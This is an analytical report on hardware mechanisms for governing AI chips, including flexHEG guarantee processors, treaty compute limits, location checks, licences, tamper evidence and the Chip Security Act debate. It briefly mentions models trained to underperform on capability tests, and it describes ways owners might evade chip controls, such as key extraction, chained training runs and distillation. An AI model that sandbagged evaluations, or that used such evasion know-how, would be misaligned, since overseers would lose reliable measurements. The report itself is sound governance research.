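The design adds a guarantee processor to an AI chip and puts both in a tamper-protected enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose processor that sits between the chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. It can sign statements such as "this model took less than a certain amount of computation to train" without giving the actual figure. Its owner, or a group of states, can also load it with rules that it enforces by blocking the chip. If someone breaks into the enclosure,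 sensors trigger the erasure of the secret keys and, if the parties want, the permanent destruction of the chip.

The designers want the guarantee processor to be open source, so that Chinese engineers could inspect processors made in America and American engineers could inspect those made in China. This addresses the problem with Nvidia's attestation, which requires everyone to trust Nvidia. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adds that two blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could then use a back door in its own processor without the other noticing.

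### One rule from treaty to chip

Suppose several states agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ operations, which is about 100,000 months of work for the example chip above. The rule would take effect roughly like this:

1. Engineers write the limit into new firmware for the guarantee processors. Every state in a small group of approvers examines it and signs it. Each processor has held the approvers' public keys since assembly and rejects firmware without all their signatures.
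2. Owners install the update. They can't ignore it for long, because each version expires after a set time, perhaps three months, and the device then locks.
3. When a developer starts a training run, the chips power off and on again to clear their memory, and each guarantee processor starts a new count at zero.
4. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a list of every chip that could have contributed to that data, with the number of operations each has done. The receiving processor merges this with its own list and keeps the higher figure for each chip.
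5. When the figures on the list add up to 10²⁶, the guarantee processor halts the run.

The list has a separate entry for each chip so that the same work isn't counted twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and passes it back. With only a running total, A would receive a count of 3,000 and add it to its own 2,000, giving 5,000. Separate entries for A and B give the correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the list for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

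An obvious way to cheat is to stop just below the limit, export the half-trained model and load it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor would accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected the data or could confirm that it was at least, say, three months old. A developer could still chain ten runs together to reach 10²⁷ operations, but Petrie and Aarne calculate that this would take at least 30 months. The rule would only delay such training, but 30 months is a long time in AI. They also concede that better algorithms would keep making models more capable under any fixed limit.

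Requiring every approver's signature prevents one country from imposing rules on the others, but it could also let one country shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign anything until the old firmware expired. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version. But a majority could then agree to a stricter rule in public and secretly extend the old firmware for its own data centres. Attestation would show which version a chip was running, unless its owner claimed it had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie's pseudocode leaves open how many signatures to require, which seems to be a question for negotiators more than engineers.

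### What states might use it for

A limit on training is one of the simpler uses. Aarne and Petrie also propose:

- tests of a model's abilities whose results a rival could trust without seeing the model
- "controlled deployment", in which one state runs another's model privately on its own flexHEG chips but can't copy it or remove its safeguards
- proof that a civilian model hasn't moved to military systems
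- a mutual veto, under which each bloc could withhold the licences that the other's chips need.

The proposals vary widely in how much they depend on unsolved problems. Counting operations is an engineering task. Testing a model's abilities reliably requires a way to stop developers from training the model to underperform, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult open problem. A chip also cannot detect intent, because a search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user means to fix them or exploit them.

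States could use flexHEGs only to verify claims and punish violations through diplomacy, or they could have the chips enforce the rules directly. Direct enforcement matters most for smuggled chips and for groups that don't fear sanctions. But a country that makes its own chips could leave the agreement by making them without flexHEGs, so the designers also expect inspectors to monitor chip factories and keep a register of powerful chips.

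Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theory model to argue that such an agreement could last. They find it would be stable if cheating gave a state at most a 75% chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning wasn't much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance of power. A rough check supports those thresholds. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both losing the race and catastrophe are worth 0, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping the agreement. But a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, with the other numbers unchanged, would gain by cheating, and hardware that makes cheating easier to detect wouldn't change its estimate of that risk.

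### How long it would take, and what exists

Building flexHEG into new AI chips would be the most secure option and the slowest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add it to all leading chips, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier of AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

Retrofitting could be quicker. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising route is to replace or reprogram the network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the data centre. All data between servers passes through it, and it can read the chips' memory. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary. Encrypting the traffic there would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of an H100's computing power, compared with 3% for the faster links between neighbouring chips. Technicians would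 then seal the server or rack in a tamper-evident enclosure. If integration went smoothly, deployment could come within two to four years. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years before retrofitting it. Both estimates come from advocates of further work, and Petrie and Aarne say their main uncertainty is whether the system can be integrated with current hardware at short notice.

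The proposals also come from a small group of people. Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report, the flexHEG series and IAPS's paper on location checks, and Petrie wrote or co-wrote both the embedded and the flexHEG designs. The proposals' shared conclusion that the approach is feasible therefore does not reflect several independent judgements.

Some of the components are already on sale. Nvidia's chips offer attestation and confidential computing, and IBM and Private Machines sell small security devices in enclosures with the highest US government security rating, though those enclosures don't have to release the 1,200 watts of heat that a large AI chip can produce. EQTY Lab and Mithril Security have been working on signed records of how a developer trained a model, which rely on existing chips and can verify a run but not prevent one. Petrie and Aarne also mention a flexHEG prototype that monitors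 a chip's power use. It falls far short of a sealed processor that can halt a training run under a treaty, which they describe only as a design. Petrie's embedded blocks are also only a proposal.

Charitable donors have paid for some of the early work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round to show that flexHEGs are feasible, funded by Jaan Tallinn, Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute. One recipient, Earendil, got $778,000 for a project on security layers, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Security Layers Project*. In *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy offered $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes, enclosures and attempts to break them. The projects it hoped to fund included a full prototype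 of ping-based location checks on leading Nvidia chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million, so Longview's maximum would cover only their lowest estimate.

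## The case against: security, feasibility and trust

Longview's grants include money for people who try to break the prototypes. Once a mechanism is in use, the chips' owners will also try to break it. They can take the hardware apart in private, and those working for a state can spend years on it.

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain why chip designers are poorly prepared for physical tampering. Most research on tamper protection concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and when the paper was written, researchers had not extensively tested known techniques on such hardware. Chipmakers also did not design the trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected part of a processor used for confidential computing, to withstand an operator who is alone with the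 machine. Researchers with physical access have already broken attestation systems in commercial use. The tools for physical attacks are getting cheaper, including electron microscopes that can image a chip's circuits and ion beams that can alter them.

### What an attacker gains from one chip

The harm an attack does depends on the mechanism. Suppose a smuggler extracts the secret key from a chip and copies it to an ordinary computer in Singapore. That computer can now answer pings on time while the chip runs in Shenzhen. But each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 2,000 chips would have to repeat the extraction 2,000 times, though a design flaw could make that easy. An inspector who visited the Singapore address would also find the chips missing.

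A stolen key could do more damage under a treaty, because another device could use it to pose as the genuine chip and sign false reports about what that chip had computed. Limits on cluster size are even more fragile. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could pass training updates between RAND's fixed sets of chips. An attacker trying to get around a licence, however, would have to defeat the check on every chip.

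### Why experts doubt today's chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, describes the security problems of on-chip verification as severe and unsolved. Baker and colleagues want verification to succeed, so their list of problems is hard to dismiss as lobbying against it.

They call the record of hardware security features "mixed at best". In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel trusted platform module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Some products have improved. Publicly known methods of bypassing an iPhone's restrictions now work only on phones that have gone years without an update. But the experts said that chipmakers rarely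 ask leading security laboratories to attack their products, and Nvidia had no programme to reward outsiders who found flaws.

Other problems would remain even if chipmakers adopted better habits. Security can reduce performance or delay a release, and customers pay for performance. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side might distrust the companies that designed and made the other's chips, as well as the people running the data centres. A chipmaker can fix some firmware remotely but usually can't fix a flaw in the silicon. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

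They conclude that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably have flaws that nobody can repair, especially if the mechanisms are complex. They also think existing features might be secure enough.

One answer is to move the checks off the AI chip. Separate devices could record a sample of the data passing between chips, or measure how much power the chips use, and inspectors could compare the results with what the owner had declared. Engineers could design these devices for security alone and attach them to chips already in use. But a device that reads a data centre's traffic could also be used to spy, so both sides would have to examine the designs, watch the manufacturing and take apart a random sample of the devices.

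### Making tampering visible

Mechanisms may not need to stop every attack. O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker can break it, and tamper-resistant if breaking it costs more than some attackers can afford. Tamper-evident hardware may not stop anyone, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has interfered with it.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that security against companies and criminal groups only has to make cheating cost more than complying. A state can afford to cheat anyway, so the right standard for states is tamper evidence, which means ensuring that an attack leaves traces. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries haven't diverted nuclear material. Ansari also doubts that even a state could alter thousands of chips one by one, and sees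 a greater danger that it would insert a back door into an entire production run during design or manufacture.

Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose an owner has tampered with 2,000 of 100,000 chips. A random sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the owner had tampered with only 20 chips, the chance would be about 3%. Sampling therefore works well for rules that are hard to break without altering many chips, but badly for the fixed set, where altering a few may be enough. It also depends on inspectors recognising tampering and on the owner being unable to swap out the altered chips before the inspection.

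Inspections also require access. States that sign an agreement can negotiate access, and Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have worked for decades while constantly escorted by the host country. But nobody will inspect smuggled chips in an undisclosed building in China. Location checks still work in this case, because inspectors can visit the place where the chips are supposed to be and see that they are missing. A licence meant to disable smuggled chips has to withstand tampering without inspections, so the security objection is much stronger against licences than against location checks.

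### Keeping sealed chips running

Without inspections, a chip would need a self-protecting enclosure like flexHEG's. The enclosure has to release heat while keeping attackers out, and it makes repairs harder.

The enclosure must also almost never raise a false alarm. If each enclosure raised one every 50 years, a cluster with 100,000 of them would have about 2,000 false alarms a year. If each alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the owner would lose $60 million a year.

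The sensors need power too, so an attacker might wait until the chip is unplugged or in transit. A battery could cover those periods. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss an enclosure that needs no battery because the chip calculates its key by measuring tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. If someone cuts the enclosure open, the measurements change and the chip can no longer produce the key. Researchers would still have to adapt the idea to hardware that runs as hot as an AI chip.

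### How mature each mechanism is

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to being built. The ratings most relevant to the proposals above are:

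| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Currently deployable |
| Location checks in software | Near-term |
| Chip register | Near-term |
| Attestation using existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Attestation that resists a determined state | Requires R&D |
| Compute metering on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off-switches | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Limits on chip-to-chip networking, such as the fixed set | Speculative |
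| Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties | Speculative |

These ratings are Ansari's own judgements, based on published work rather than a survey of engineers. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Companies or governments may have made unpublished progress. Still, the low ratings for licences and flexHEG fit what the designers of those mechanisms concede, and Fleet Intelligence suggests that the rating for location checks is about right, at least for willing customers.

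The narrower mechanisms are generally closer to ready. A chip only has to sign a number to answer a ping, but enforcing a limit on training requires meters that the owner can't reset, memory that survives a power cut, and secure links between these parts and thousands of other chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that each additional part of the chip that a monitor can read gives attackers another target and makes the customer's secrets more likely to leak. They see more promise in small security modules with few functions, because engineers can check these more thoroughly, even mathematically.

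Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each security block in Petrie's off-switch once designers add defences against attackers who monitor the circuit's power use or disturb its voltage. Power monitoring is less of a threat than Ansari suggests, because the blocks hold no secret key to steal, but detecting voltage attacks would take extra circuitry.

### Chips beyond the mechanism's reach

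Even a perfect new mechanism would do nothing about chips sold without it. CSET found that hardware is the most secure way to make chips sign location messages, but it favoured firmware because a hardware change can't cover chips already in use. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) dismisses firmware as the least bad of the options. Some chips under export controls don't have a trusted execution environment (TEE). And a smuggler who already has older chips in China has no reason to install an update that reveals where they are.

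The number of unprotected chips keeps growing until designers finish a mechanism, so O'Gara and colleagues favour methods that can be added to existing hardware. Older chips matter less each year as newer ones outperform them. A rule covering only new exports could still protect the most valuable chips, but only if buyers couldn't get equally good chips elsewhere.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest exempting gaming GPUs to protect privacy, but they also cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines converting gaming cards for use in AI data centres. Other chips come from manufacturers outside the scheme, including Chinese ones. The availability of these alternatives limits both location checks and licences. This is tolerable for export controls while Chinese chips are clearly worse, but it could cause a treaty to fail unless inspectors also monitored the chip factories.

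Ansari argues that time is short, because governments can impose features on most advanced chips only while a few companies make them. In Ansari's scenarios, that leverage lasts until about 2032 if things go badly and 2036 if they go well. Work that started in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034, based on CNAS's timetable plus another four years for wide deployment. The first mechanisms might arrive just as governments lose the power to require them. The end dates are rough, but they are a reason to start with mechanisms that need no new silicon.

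New training methods also threaten some mechanisms. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and connected by the ordinary internet. In one such project, INTELLECT-1, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Models of this size are small by current standards, but the trend weakens the fixed set. A developer can also get around limits on training compute by training a large model, never releasing it, and using its outputs to train a smaller one that stays under the limit. Neither method has much effect on location checks, and a licence requirement can still stop an unauthorised chip however its owner trains models.

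### A new way to attack the chip

Critics of the Chip Security Act also worry that a mandated feature would harm honest customers. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that a global ping system would create two new targets for attackers: the modified trusted execution environment (TEE) in each chip, and the network of 39 to 500 servers that would send the pings. It says a communication path into the TEE would expose the data the TEE is meant to protect. Attackers could also flood the servers with traffic or manipulate the ping delays.

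The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that the same chips are sold in the United States and allied countries. A hostile government that found a flaw could locate the chips in military systems and critical infrastructure, or perhaps disable them.

The H100 already answers similar requests in ordinary attestation, so R Street's claim that a ping would defeat the TEE's whole purpose is too strong. But new firmware can contain new mistakes, and a flaw in privileged code may give an attacker far more than the chip's location. A legal mandate would also put the same mistake in many chips. According to CSIS, the bill would require Commerce to ensure that mechanisms don't introduce exploitable vulnerabilities, and would postpone remote slowdowns until after a feasibility study. The draft that CSIS reviewed didn't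 explain how officials would verify locations if someone compromised the TEEs.

Routing pings through proxy networks can only make a chip look further away, so an owner could not defeat location checks this way as easily as Tech Policy Press claims. Its concern about location records is more serious, because a database of every advanced chip's address would be valuable to spies or saboteurs. The operator could reduce that risk by recording only whether each chip was outside the restricted countries.

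The attack-surface argument applies to both location checks and licences. Shutting down the ping servers would deprive officials of information for a while, whereas shutting down a system that issues licences would eventually stop chips from working. Offline licences reduce the dependence on a network, but attackers would still have a strong incentive to steal the signing key.

### Back doors and the H20

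In July 2025, soon after the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the chip, citing calls by US lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, said publicly that they had no kill switches or spyware either, and argued that adding such features would help hackers and undermine trust in American technology.

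China's questioning shows that a proposal in Congress can give a foreign government grounds for suspicion before anyone has built the mechanism. It doesn't show that the H20 had a back door. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so it may have welcomed a reason to discourage H20 purchases.

Nvidia's argument is stronger against remote shutdown than against location checks. A chip that sends a signed reply to a ping doesn't give anyone control over it, so it is wrong to call this feature a kill switch. Buyers might still worry that the US government would demand remote shutdown once location checks were in place.

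### Who controls the licences

The manufacturer or regulator that renewed licences under CNAS's plan would have considerable power over the companies and countries that depend on the chips. An American government could use that power to punish a domestic company it disliked or pressure an ally in a trade dispute. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use such systems for surveillance and control, and that the office in charge would attract attackers even if its staff were honest. They cite the Clipper chip, which was never widely used, partly because people objected to the government's access.

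Ansari considers remote shutdown a political problem that better engineering alone can't solve. Countries that import chips won't want another state to be able to turn off their data centres, and the IAEA has no comparable power over nuclear plants. Ansari therefore rates remote shutdown as politically speculative, even though the technology only "requires R&D".

Supporters of licences reply that chipmakers could publish the design of the mechanism, though not of the whole chip, so that buyers could look for hidden functions. Several governments could each hold part of the signing power, so that none could shut down chips alone. Laws could limit what officials may see and when they may act, and courts could review their decisions.

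Baker and colleagues describe another option, in which a rival sees the licences but can't withhold them. A country would set aside a few of its own chips to approve licence requests from the others. The rival would monitor all communication with those few chips to know how many licences the country had issued. Sabotage of the approving chips could still cut off the supply of licences, so the country would keep spares in secure places.

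This would remove most of the danger of abuse, but also the ability to stop a violation. It could suit two rivals verifying a treaty, since each could respond by other means if the figures looked wrong, but it would be useless against a smuggler. Sharing the signing power keeps the ability to stop chips, but several governments would have to agree before anything happens. Location checks avoid most of this problem, since a dishonest operator could directly do no more than misreport or leak where a chip is.

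### Would buyers go elsewhere?

Critics expect mandated features to cost American companies sales. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that the bill would make foreign buyers question the reliability of American AI technology, and recommends giving BIS more money and staff instead. TechNet, a technology trade group, raises concerns about data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over data within its borders. Tech Policy Press adds that law-abiding companies would pay for the system and deal with its false alarms, while experienced smugglers evaded it. It favours stricter vetting of customers and closer supervision of resellers and cloud companies.

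The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that checks would increase exports. Without them, it argues, BIS must either restrict sales broadly, which sends buyers to Chinese suppliers, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious. They think mechanisms could spare some countries from new controls, but that officials would need extremely high confidence in the mechanisms before lifting existing controls.

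The effect on sales would depend on what buyers got in return for answering pings. A company might gladly accept the requirement if it avoided a long wait for an export licence, but a company that could already buy chips freely would only be taking on a new obligation. The lost-sales objection is therefore strongest where a mandate comes without looser export controls, and the Chip Security Act's central requirement is the mandate.

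Nvidia has decided to require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States, which it wouldn't have done if it expected many of them to leave. This suggests that the sales lost to location checks would be bearable. However, those customers have few good alternatives at present, and a monitoring tool that runs on their own servers is much easier for them to accept than a chip that someone else can switch off.
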